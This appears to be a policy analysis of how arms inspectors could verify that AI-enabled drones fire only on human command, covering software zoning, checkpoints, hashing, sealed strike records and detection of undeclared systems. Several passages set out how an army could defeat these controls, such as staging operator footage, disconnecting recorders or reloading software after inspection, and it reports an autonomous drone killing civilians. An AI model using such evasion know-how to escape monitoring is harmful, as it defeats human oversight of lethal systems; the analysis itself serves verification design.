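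Airlines also send trained observers to sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note the crew's mistakes. Crews tolerate this because the airline promises not to identify or punish anyone. An arms inspectorate could leave operators' names out of its reports, but it could not promise their government that a bad result would have no consequences.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows the risk of recording human overseers but rarely checking the recordings. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person employed to supervise it was looking at a phone. A camera in the car was pointed at the supervisor, but US accident investigators found that the company's managers rarely checked the recordings. Remote staff who assist driverless taxis often have a different job, responding to requests for help from the cars. Their response times measure their availability, but reveal little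 about whether they would notice a problem that the car had missed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences, and concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

Nuclear control rooms probably have the strictest regime. US regulators license the operators individually, limit their working hours, and require them to pass a simulator test every year. Even so, in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission had inspectors based at the plant, but it acted only after someone reported what was happening on the night shift.

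## Inspecting drones and other mobile systems before use

Testing human operators is only useful if the weapon cannot fire without them, so inspectors who visit a drone base have to establish that this is true of the drones there. They cannot tell by looking, because autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely, as Kallenborn notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025).

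A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, notes that inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and the points under the wings where weapons attach. But around 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he did not expect them to give up these weapons soon. Without a ban, inspectors would have to find out what a drone's computers can do, and armies guard that information closely.

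### Opening only the weapon-release system

In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes an alternative to giving inspectors access to all of a drone's software. Many experts had assumed full access was necessary, since any part left unopened could hide a program that fires the weapon. Mittelsteadt accepts that states would never agree to this and that inspectors could not make sense of all the code. His alternative starts from the fact that a drone is a collection of subsystems, such as those for sensing, navigation, communication and firing. A rule that a person must approve each shot mainly concerns the subsystem that releases the weapon.

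He divides the drone into two kinds of zone. Inspectors can examine the code and hardware in a verification zone, which includes the weapon-release system. A quarantine zone stays closed to them and might contain the operating system, the fuel management and the army's best target-recognition software. Inspectors assume that AI controls everything in the quarantine zone, whatever the army tells them. They then only have to show that nothing in that zone can make the weapon fire.

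The simplest way to ensure this is to leave out the wire between the two zones. If the release system needs some information from the closed part, such as a target's coordinates, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a program that every instruction to the release system has to pass through. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI send coordinates but block it from sending "fire". The program only decides which messages to let through, so it can be short, and inspectors could probably read and understand all of it.

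### One command in two drones

Suppose an operator orders two identical-looking drones to launch a missile, and both obey. The details below are illustrative, but the difference between the designs is the one that matters in Mittelsteadt's scheme.

| Step | Design that passes | Design that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The operator presses the button | The control station signs the command with the operator's digital key | The same |
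| The command reaches the drone | An open receiver hands it to the checkpoint | The main computer, which is closed to inspectors, receives it |
| The drone processes the command | The checkpoint confirms that the signature is valid and the command is new | The main computer does something that inspectors cannot see |
| The missile launches | The checkpoint switches on the release circuit | The main computer sends its own "fire" message, and the release system obeys |
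| Later, the drone's AI sends "fire" by itself | The checkpoint blocks the message because it has no valid signature | The release system cannot tell the difference, and launches another missile |

The second drone fails the inspection even if its army is honest and its AI would never send the message. Inspectors have not found a violation, but they cannot rule one out. A demonstration would not help, since both drones would wait for the operator during it.

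Mittelsteadt's rule requires the whole path from the operator to the weapon to be open to inspection, but armies may not want inspectors to examine their radios. Digital signatures might solve this, because a radio that inspectors haven't examined could carry a signed command but could not forge one. The signing key would have to be kept out of the drone, because otherwise the drone's AI could sign its own commands.

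Inspectors would also need to know that the checkpoint's chip runs the code they read. An advanced chip is too complex to examine without destroying it, but Harack and colleagues note that simple, older kinds of chip can be imaged reliably. A checkpoint does so little that it could probably run on one of those.

Inspectors can infer little about a fleet from one compliant drone. By the IAEA's sampling formula, if a state had altered 50 of its 500 drones, inspectors would need to check about 30 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If it had altered only five, they would need to check about 225.

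Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the parts of existing drones are often too interconnected to separate into zones, that a checkpoint may slow the system down, and that openness makes hacking easier. He expects armies to make the changes gradually as they replace their weapons. Designers who know which zone inspectors will open can keep secret technology out of it, but this doesn't help with drones that are already built.

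### When the drone is the missile

The scheme suits a drone that launches missiles. Many attack drones instead carry an explosive charge and crash into the target, so steering is part of the attack. A checkpoint could control the circuit that arms the explosive, but its usefulness would depend on when the pilot armed it.

UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* describes the TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres, which takes 14 to 18 seconds at 100 km/h. If the pilot arms the explosive before the module takes over, the checkpoint shows that a person armed it, but not that the drone will stay on the target the pilot chose. To check that, inspectors would have to examine the guidance software, which is probably what the manufacturer most wants to keep secret.

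### Looking for AI chips

If an army refuses to show any code, inspectors could look for AI chips instead. A release system with no AI chip, and no connection to one, is probably not under AI control. Inspectors could make this check today, and it would reveal fewer secrets than reading code. Mittelsteadt calls it blunt and recommends it as a "first pass".

He based the idea partly on a 2019 forecast that within five years, 70% of the chips in AI systems would be designed only for AI. He also assumed that an army that spends millions on an autonomous weapon would buy the best chips for it, though he granted that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones.

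Autonomy has since become much cheaper. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a Ukrainian drone in the $500 class with AI guidance for its final approach. RBC-Ukraine puts the price of a TFL-1 module at $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent gives roughly $70 for the same company's modules. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes modules of this type as compact chips with built-in software, sometimes with a camera, that fit many kinds of drone. A technician could add an AI chip to a drone the day after inspectors found none in it.

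Some of the most autonomous weapons still contain special chips. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone chose its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer built to run AI, in the wreckage. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the object-recognition code on it was unencrypted and still readable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* calls this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The evidence comes from investigators on one side of the war. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports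 that another Russian drone, the V2U, also carries a Jetson Orin. Only a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

Finding an AI chip does not prove that a drone is autonomous, because the chip may only help it navigate without GPS. Kallenborn agrees, but thinks the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence against autonomy, which seems to overstate the case. The Israeli Harpy was attacking radars without supervision long before anyone put AI chips in drones, because it could home in on their signals. Ordinary processors can also run small image-recognition models, though slowly. Heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer, in the "tracker"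 of a Russian strike drone, but does not establish that the computer ran AI. The absence of an AI chip is therefore some evidence that a drone cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, but almost no evidence that it cannot attack a radar without supervision.

Harack and colleagues suggest a more demanding version, in which the state shows that the drone has too little computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or electrical power for full autonomy. Engineers could show this now, but the limit would soon be out of date. By one estimate, mentioned earlier, algorithms for running language models become about three times as efficient each year. If image recognition improved at the same rate, a computer with a tenth of the computing power needed today would be good enough in about two years. Armies also have legitimate uses for computing power on human-controlled drones, such as navigating when an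 enemy jams GPS.

### Hashes and stray signals

Once inspectors have approved a drone's software, they can store its hash, as they would for a file of model weights, and compare it at the next visit to see whether anyone has changed the software. The mathematics is mature. Anyone who broke the hash function behind Bitcoin could make a fortune, but Mittelsteadt noted that nobody had done so.

Inspectors can't rely on a drone to calculate the hash of its own software, because altered software can return the original hash. They would have to read the memory with their own equipment, which might expose the code, or rely on a trusted part inside the drone. Harack and colleagues sketch another approach, in which a chip has to solve a new puzzle within a time limit, perhaps 50 milliseconds, that it could meet only with the declared model already in memory. They left the design of such a puzzle to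 future work.

A matching hash also shows only that the software hasn't changed. According to RBC-Ukraine, the TFL-1 has a manual mode and two AI modes. Switching modes need not change the program, so its hash could be the same whether the pilot or the AI was tracking the target. Inspectors would have to include the settings in the hash, and forbid or disable the modes that break the rule.

Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that hashes the drone's software from time to time and broadcasts the result. This would catch changes between visits, but armies would probably object to a weapon that regularly transmits, since an enemy could use the signal to find it. Another option he considers is giving inspectors a scrambled copy of the code that still runs, but when he wrote, experts could crack the best scrambling methods in about a day.

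Mittelsteadt also proposes using Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic signals electronics give off as they run. A sensor on the drone would learn the signal patterns of the approved software and report any unfamiliar ones, without reading the code. He cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that used nearly the same method to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time, but the sensor he describes for arms control was still theoretical.

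Catching malware is easier than catching a state that has helped to install the sensor and can practise against it. Signals change as chips age, and power lines or jamming equipment may disturb them. If the sensor gave one false alarm per 1,000 hours of flight, a fleet of 1,000 drones that each flew an hour a day would produce an average of one false alarm a day. An attack mode gives off no signal until it is switched on, so the sensor could miss it until the drone was already using it.

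### Locking a model into a drone

Harack and colleagues also consider binding an approved model to one device, so that the model cannot run anywhere else and the device cannot run any other model. They call this speculative and outline it roughly as follows:

1. Engineers seal the drone's AI chip in an enclosure whose tiny physical irregularities act as a secret key. If anyone opens or damages the enclosure, the key is lost.
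2. As they load the approved model, the chip encrypts it with that key.
3. They blow fuses inside the enclosure, which prevents anyone from installing another model.
4. The model runs only with the help of the key, and never sits in memory in readable form.

A sealed enclosure around the chip, if it worked, would give inspectors much better evidence than a hash, and an enemy who captured the drone could not copy the model. But a combat drone vibrates, heats up and lands hard. Harack and colleagues do not know whether the enclosure could survive these conditions or would deform and disable the drone. The army could also bypass the sealed chip by adding a second one.

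Manufacturers already use simpler locks when they serve the owner's interests. RBC-Ukraine reports that TFL-1 modules work only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian forces cannot use captured ones. A treaty needs a lock that the drone's owner cannot open. Such a lock is much harder to build because the owner has the drone, the engineers and plenty of time.

In a less drastic version, the device would encrypt the model with its own key and produce a fingerprint of the result. Inspectors could check the fingerprint later, possibly even in wreckage, without seeing the model. Harack and colleagues knew of no existing hardware that could do this, and thought developing it might take several years of focused work.

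### After the inspectors leave

An update can change a drone's software hours after the drone passes inspection. This is the main reason Altmann considers it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously. He proposes checking records after an attack instead.

Frequent inspections would not help much, because with a day's notice an army could reload the approved software before the inspectors arrived and remove it after they left. Blowing fuses would prevent this, but armies often have good reasons to update their software, such as fixing faults or responding to a new kind of jamming.

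As a compromise, a drone might accept only software that both the army and the inspectorate had signed. Harack and colleagues describe something similar, a chip that runs only licensed models, though reliable licensing systems did not yet exist. In a war, the army would have to wait for an international body to approve a software fix while its drones were crashing. It would almost certainly want a way to bypass the signature requirement, but inspectors could not then rely on that requirement.

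Mittelsteadt's zones reduce this problem. If the checkpoint controls every path to the weapon, the army can change the navigation and target recognition software every week without affecting the inspection. Only the checkpoint has to stay the same, and because it is a short program that checks signatures, it should rarely need an update.

The remote-command loophole is harder to close by inspecting the drone. Inspectors may prove that a drone fires only on an outside command, but a computer can send that command with a valid signature, and the checkpoint would then release the missile. Harack and colleagues note that needing an outside command would still limit the weapon, since it has to stay in contact with the sender and an enemy can jam a radio link. But jamming does not affect drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the control station and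 test whether the person there makes the decisions.

Built-in monitors have a similar weakness. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether secure hardware could give assurances about how a drone makes decisions. It warns that a state could stop the verification and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind. It would be most fragile just before a war, when a state would have the most to gain from stopping first.

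### Inspections that answer only yes or no

Inspectors do not need to know how a weapon works if they can reliably answer one question about it. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, is a good precedent. Its inspectors told types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper adds that no comparable measurement could reveal harmful AI behaviour in advance.

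Harack and colleagues point to a more elaborate method for nuclear warheads, which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues published in 2016. It is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, meant to show that two objects are the same without revealing anything else about them. The inspected state presents the warhead to be checked and a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each one onto a set of detectors. The resulting picture would normally reveal the design, so the state secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of the expected picture.

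Suppose a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. The state preloads the first with a count of 700 and the second with 300. After the test, both show 1,000, apart from small random variations, and the inspectors learn nothing about the warhead's shape. If the warhead is a fake, some of the totals will be wrong.

The state might try to preload the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead. A set prepared for the fake has a one-in-two chance of ending up behind the reference warhead and exposing the fraud. If the two sides repeat the test ten times with fresh detectors, the chance of the fraud going undetected falls to about one in 1,000.

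Such a scan could confirm that two drones have the same parts, but not that they run the same software, so inspectors would also need a digital comparison. Harack and colleagues describe a facility that both sides would secure and verify together, so that neither could tamper with the equipment brought there. A computer in the facility could read a drone's memory, compare it with an approved copy and report only "same" or "different". This would show whether the drone matched the copy on the day of the inspection.

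The reference is also harder to establish for drones than for warheads. Inspectors can choose a reference warhead from a deployed missile, because a state is unlikely to rely on fakes for its own defence. A drone from a front-line unit would be just as authentic, but it might break the rule in the same way as all the others. Someone would first have to examine one drone thoroughly enough to know that it complied, which would expose the secrets that the yes-or-no method was meant to protect. Harack and colleagues think that methods for evaluating a secret weapon design without exposing it are theoretically possible but still speculative.

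### "Very limited" now, "limited" later

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, they expect rules on data centres to be verifiable without such limits.

The main objection to inspection is that almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy find a countermeasure. This is convincing for a new weapon in peacetime, but less so for drones already in combat, because the enemy collects the wreckage, as Ukraine did with the Molniya and its readable code. Wreckage is incomplete and often outdated, though, and no army would reveal the design of its current model just because the enemy had pieces of the last one. The objection is also weaker for a release circuit than for a guidance system, since a release circuit built for inspection need not contain much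 that would help an enemy.

They also emphasize that the necessary hardware does not exist yet, though money and time may change that. Work on the equipment for verifying the INF Treaty began years before anyone signed it. The software-update problem looks harder to solve, because better hardware would not remove the conflict between an army that needs to change its software quickly and inspectors who need it to stay the same.

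The verdict depends partly on the study's scope. Harack and colleagues deliberately considered the hardest cases and gave little attention to methods that rely on people and institutions. They also covered detailed rules about how a model behaves. A rule that a person must approve each shot requires less verification, because inspectors can ignore the model if they can show that it has no way to fire the weapon. Harack and colleagues write that limiting what AI can control on a weapon appears technically possible, and doubt only that states would tolerate the inspections.

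The assessment of "limited" may therefore be too pessimistic for a few hundred large, expensive drones with separate release systems, especially if states confine the treaty to the weapons that worry them most, but it is probably too optimistic for small attack drones. Inspectors could spend a day confirming that a small drone needs a pilot, and a soldier could then plug in a $70 module that lets it operate without one.

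## Using records to show who decided

If a soldier can make a drone autonomous as soon as the inspectors have left, an inspectorate might do better to check each attack afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed that armies seal a record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon and release it if there is good reason to suspect that no person ordered the attack. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argued that it may be impractical to verify that an army has no autonomous weapons, since a missing software feature leaves no trace, but quite possible to verify that a person decided on each attack, since an order to fire can leave one.

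### What wreckage and witnesses settled in Libya

Without sealed records, investigators have to rely on wreckage, witnesses and intelligence. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo, relied on such evidence to describe how forces of the Tripoli government pursued a retreating enemy in 2020. It reported that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

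The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. According to an ICRC casebook, a pilot can fly it or it can steer itself using machine vision. The panel's "or" leaves open which weapons hit whom, and its remark about programming concerns what the drones could do. The passage gives no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Kallenborn notes that the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency denied that the Kargu-2 had operated this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems could field the technology. An outsider cannot tell from the panel's account who is right.

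Wreckage is much better for identifying a weapon than for showing whether a person was controlling it. In January 2020 a drone attack killed 32 students at a military college in Tripoli. Libyan army engineers collected the fragments and, in a report the panel reproduced, identified a Chinese Blue Arrow 7 missile with laser guidance. Laser guidance usually means something was aiming a beam at the target, but the fragments could not show whether a person was aiming it.

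Kallenborn is more hopeful about wreckage, partly because Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lose huge numbers of them. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and video, and if it has no way to receive commands, it almost certainly attacked by itself. However, military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators lack the reference files they have for commercial models, so it was lucky that the code in the Molniya from Zaporizhzhia was readable.

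Observers can also look for reactions too fast for a person, or for swarms too large for any plausible number of operators. Kallenborn concedes that drones following preset GPS routes can look much the same, at least until something unexpected happens that autonomous drones would adapt to. These clues are probably most useful for deciding which attacks to ask about.

### The glass-box scheme

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme uses a device they call a glass box, because inspectors can examine all its hardware and software. The box holds hashes and times, while the army keeps the records themselves. It works as follows:

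1. The army registers its remotely operated weapons with a treaty organization. Inspectors check that each weapon and each operator's console has a working glass box.
2. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves with codes, perhaps stored in physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
3. The console records what the operator sees, the commands it receives, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
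4. When the operator orders an attack, the console's glass box computes a hash of the record for the moments leading up to the order. It stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier".
5. The glass box on the weapon detects the launch, notes the time, and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
6. The console sends its identifier to the weapon, where the second box stores it as evidence that the two were in contact.
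7. Inspectors visit from time to time and copy the hashes and times.
8. If evidence suggests that an attack broke the rule, the organization asks the army for the record, computes its hash again and compares the result with the stored one.

Gubrud later suggested that inspectors might also request some records at random. Altmann's 2024 article kept both ideas and added remote collection, in which consoles send their hashes to a national server and the organization downloads them over a secure channel. Under the original design, if inspectors collected hashes once a month, an army that learned how to open a glass box would have up to a month to replace an embarrassing record and its hash. Remote collection closes this gap because the army can't replace a record undetected once the organization has its hash.

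*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents in business and anchors the hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single user can secretly rewrite. Its stated aim is to let a later investigator tell whether a record has been altered. It leaves preventing the harm to other safeguards.

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of independent experts, also considered verification. Its four-page brief, *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), outlines challenges and possible solutions for verifying a binding rule, such as a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The panel meant the brief to inform policy makers and did not propose a verification regime, so the brief offers no alternative to the glass-box scheme.

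### One disputed strike

Suppose a drone fires a missile that hits a minibus outside a village at about 14:07, and a neighbouring state claims that the drone chose the target itself.

| Time | At console 17 | On drone 212 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06:41.0 | The operator selects the vehicle | |
| 14:06:58.2 | The operator orders the attack, and the box seals the record | |
| 14:06:59.0 | | The box detects a missile launch |
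| 14:06:59.6 | | The box receives the console's identifier |

The inspectorate already holds the last three times. Two months later it asks for the record, and the army hands it over. The hash matches, so nobody has altered the record since the attack. The video shows a hand selecting the minibus and, 17 seconds later, pressing the button.

Inspectors could then report that an order to fire came from console 17 at 14:06:58, that drone 212 launched a missile 0.8 seconds later, and that the console and drone were in contact. This would be strong evidence against the neighbour's claim, and far more than anyone could establish about the Kargu-2.

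An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or two a day, so if nobody had synchronized the boxes since the day before, inspectors still could not be sure that the order came first. It would be safer to send the identifier *before* the launch and have the drone wait for it, as Mittelsteadt's checkpoint would wait for a signed command. Inspectors would also need to know that this missile hit this minibus. Otherwise the army could hand over the genuine record of another strike at about the same time. Gubrud mentions that records might be tied to places as well as times, which would help.

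The record would not show whether the operator knew that the vehicle was a minibus. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult even to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator can lend their key to someone else, and a video of a person's hands does not show their face.

Inspectors could, however, see what the operator saw. If the software had outlined the minibus in red and labelled it a military vehicle, they would know that the operator could have relied on that label. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell combatants from civilians without target-recognition software. Many armies would reject this standard, but inspectors could use the recording to check whether at least part of it had been met.

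A less tidy case would leave them with findings like these:

| What inspectors find | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's box logged a launch but has no identifier from a console | Jamming cut the link just after the launch | The drone fired by itself |
| The console's time is later than the launch | The clocks disagreed | Someone added the approval afterwards |
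| The record does not match its hash | The file is damaged | Someone edited it |
| The army cannot produce the record | A bomb destroyed the headquarters | The army is hiding it |
| Neither box logged anything | Another army carried out the strike | The army used an unregistered drone or disconnected the boxes |

One missing record proves little in wartime. But if an army failed to produce 40 of the 100 records requested and had lost only two of its consoles, its excuses would be hard to believe.

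### Staged and missing records

A record can match its hash even if it was false when it was made. An army could let a drone choose its own targets while a soldier sits at the console and presses buttons for the camera. It could also feed the console an old video of hands, or have an AI model generate a new one, which was hardly a concern in 2013.

The scheme does make staging harder. The army has to fake the record at the time of the attack, before it knows which attacks anyone will question. The fake also has to agree with the drone's data, which a separate box has sealed. Inspectors will notice if the operator appears to select a truck on the northern road while the drone's sensors are tracking a minibus on the southern one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* lists this mismatch between the approved action and the executed one among the threats to any such log. Random requests would also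 turn up crude fakes, such as the same pair of hands making the same movements in 30 attacks.

Machine-generated approvals are one form of staging. Gubrud and Altmann would require an "unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" by the operator, perhaps with a confirmation step, and suggest that a treaty might forbid control by brain-computer interface. A camera on the controls would expose a simple script that sends approvals, because the footage would show nobody touching the controls when the launch order was given. A conscript who presses the button whenever a light comes on would still produce flawless records, so inspectors would need the tests of overseers' attention described earlier to detect him.

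Missing records are harder to deal with, because random requests can only cover attacks that left a hash. Suppose an army has sealed 10,000 records of drone attacks, and 100 of them show a launch without a human order. Inspectors who requested 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 100. But if the army had disconnected the boxes for those attacks, it could hand over the other 9,900 records without revealing those launches.

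Serial numbers would help a little, because if each identifier carried a number and a hash of the previous one, nobody could remove an entry from the middle of the log without leaving a gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, might prevent an operator in a data centre from deleting a record or avoiding making one. The equivalent on a drone would be a weapon that can't fire unless its glass box is working. Armies would dislike that, since a faulty box would disarm the drone in the middle of a battle. Counting missiles, as discussed earlier, would provide a rough check from outside.

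Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. He recommends developing the boxes in simulations first and testing hardware later with states' help.

### When the link goes down

The scheme depends on a radio link that an enemy will be trying to jam, yet Altmann does not discuss jamming in his 2024 article. If a drone launches a missile and flies home, a brief loss of contact still leaves inspectors with the console's sealed record of the order and the drone's sealed record of the launch. They lack only proof that the console and drone were in contact.

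Drones that crash into their targets are a bigger problem, because they destroy their own records. Altmann proposes that, just before the attack, such a drone send its data to the control station, where software would compute and store both hashes. He notes that somebody still has to work out the rules for this. Storing the hashes at the station would avoid putting a glass box on every $500 drone, but the scheme would lose its independent record. If the station never receives data about an attack, there will be no record of it.

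The link between pilot and drone often fails during the final approach, when a guidance module like the TFL-1 takes over. The record might then end 14 to 18 seconds before impact, so it would show which target the pilot chose but not whether the drone stayed on it. If a drone flew out of contact from the start, as the UN panel believed the Kargu-2 could, the army's records would show the launch but not anyone choosing a target. Under a rule that requires approval for each target, those records would be evidence of a breach, and the army would have a strong motive to get rid of them.

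Drones on fibre-optic cables are the exception. Jamming doesn't affect them, so the control station could record the attack almost to the moment of impact.

Altmann argued in 2024 that a ban was still possible because weapons that search an area for targets hardly existed, so armies would not have to give up anything they depended on. That argument has weakened. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* reports that autonomous weapons cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. An army that relies on them because jamming blocks remote control would have to change how it fights before its records could show compliance.

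### Storage, secrets and delay

Storage is the weakest objection. If an army kept one minute of video for each attack from three cameras, each recording at five megabits per second, it would store about 112 megabytes per attack. A million attacks would take up about 112 terabytes, which fits on six large hard drives. The treaty organization would need even less space. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes and a time stamp perhaps eight, so the identifiers for a million attacks would take up 40 megabytes. Altmann points out that armies already record their remote attacks routinely, and considers the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. His argument is convincing for large drones, but less so for a glass box on a very cheap one.

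Secrecy is a more serious concern. Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who stole the organization's database would find only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the times. An enemy who obtained the times within days could see when each console was busy, and might infer when an offensive was being prepared or which unit was exhausted. An army could hide the number and timing of attacks by combining each day's identifiers into a single hash before sending it, but until the army released the details, inspectors would have less information for deciding what to request.

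Releasing a record exposes more, including how sharp the drone's camera is and how its crew picks targets. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the state could reveal only selected details. This would not work with one hash for the whole record, because blanking out a single second of video would break the match. The glass box would have to hash each piece separately and then hash the list of those hashes. The army could then release some pieces and only the hashes of the others. Inspectors could still confirm that these matched the original record, but the army would choose which pieces to leave out.

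Altmann's main protection for secrets is delay. The organization would request a record only when it no longer mattered to the fighting, probably after some months and not much longer than a year. That might be enough in a short war, but in a long one an army may still be using the same cameras and tactics two years later and could keep arguing that its records are too recent to release.

Delay also means that the finding comes too late to help the people in the minibus, and possibly too late for Nitze's test, under which the other side must be able to respond before the cheater benefits. An army could win a campaign with autonomous drones and face questions about them only the following spring. Gubrud argued in 2014 that rigorous checks in suspicious cases would be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons, because the military benefits were "uncertain and hypothetical". Those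 benefits now look much less hypothetical.

### The recorder in automated cars

States have already agreed that some cars must record whether a person or a machine was in control. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate in place of the driver. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. Cars with these systems must carry a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over, or switching off because the driver has intervened.

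The recorder serves nearly the same purpose as the glass box. According to a presentation published by the ITU (2021), the UN telecommunications agency, such recorders are meant to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the system and the driver. Meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, list the main aims as monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control, with determining liability a permitted but secondary use. Such a log would also suit a drone that can switch between manual and AI modes. It has the same limit, though, because it may not show whether a driver who was formally in control was watching the road.

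In June 2026 a UN body adopted wider rules for automated driving, which also require a recorder whose data is available for oversight (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists China and the United States among the markets that endorsed them. The objections came from industry and were fairly mild. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), by CLEPA, the European association of car suppliers, warns that excessive data requirements could needlessly raise storage costs. One proposal that year, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would have required cars to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

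States probably accepted the recorder because it placed so little burden on them. Manufacturers wanted common rules so that they could sell the same car in many countries, and the recorder was a condition of getting them. The data can embarrass a carmaker or a driver but rarely a government, and it goes to domestic authorities. For instance, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes how the British regulator asks manufacturers to explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps it. No foreign inspector is involved, and the log contains nothing of military use to an enemy.

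An army has none of these reasons to agree, but like a carmaker, it has an interest in being able to refute a false accusation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states may want to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop, especially to avoid escalating a conflict by accident. Altmann thinks states could start without a treaty by lodging their hashes with an intermediary both sides trust. Armed drones that patrol a disputed border in peacetime would be sensible ones to try this with, because their communication links usually work, they seldom fire, and after a shot both governments would have good reason to ask whether anyone had ordered it.

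## Looking for systems that were never declared

Sealed records can settle disputes only about drones that carry a recorder. An army that registers 500 drones and keeps another 50 in a barn could pass every check on the 500, much as Iraq passed inspections of its declared nuclear sites. To judge whether a declaration is complete, inspectors have to look for undeclared systems.

Inspectors' chances of finding an undeclared system depend mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of AI agreements into controlling the chips that inspectors already monitor, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. They were writing about agreements on AI development, but breaking a human-oversight rule already takes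 very little computing power.

### A large data centre

The computers at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre, draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's earlier *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first at 1,037 MW. About one in five of these estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

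A state could hardly hide a site this big. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so the site needs rows of huge chillers. It also needs substations and power lines that satellites can see. Large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which leaves plenty of time to notice one. A finished underwater site would be hard to detect, but satellites could spot the work of building and maintaining it, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026).

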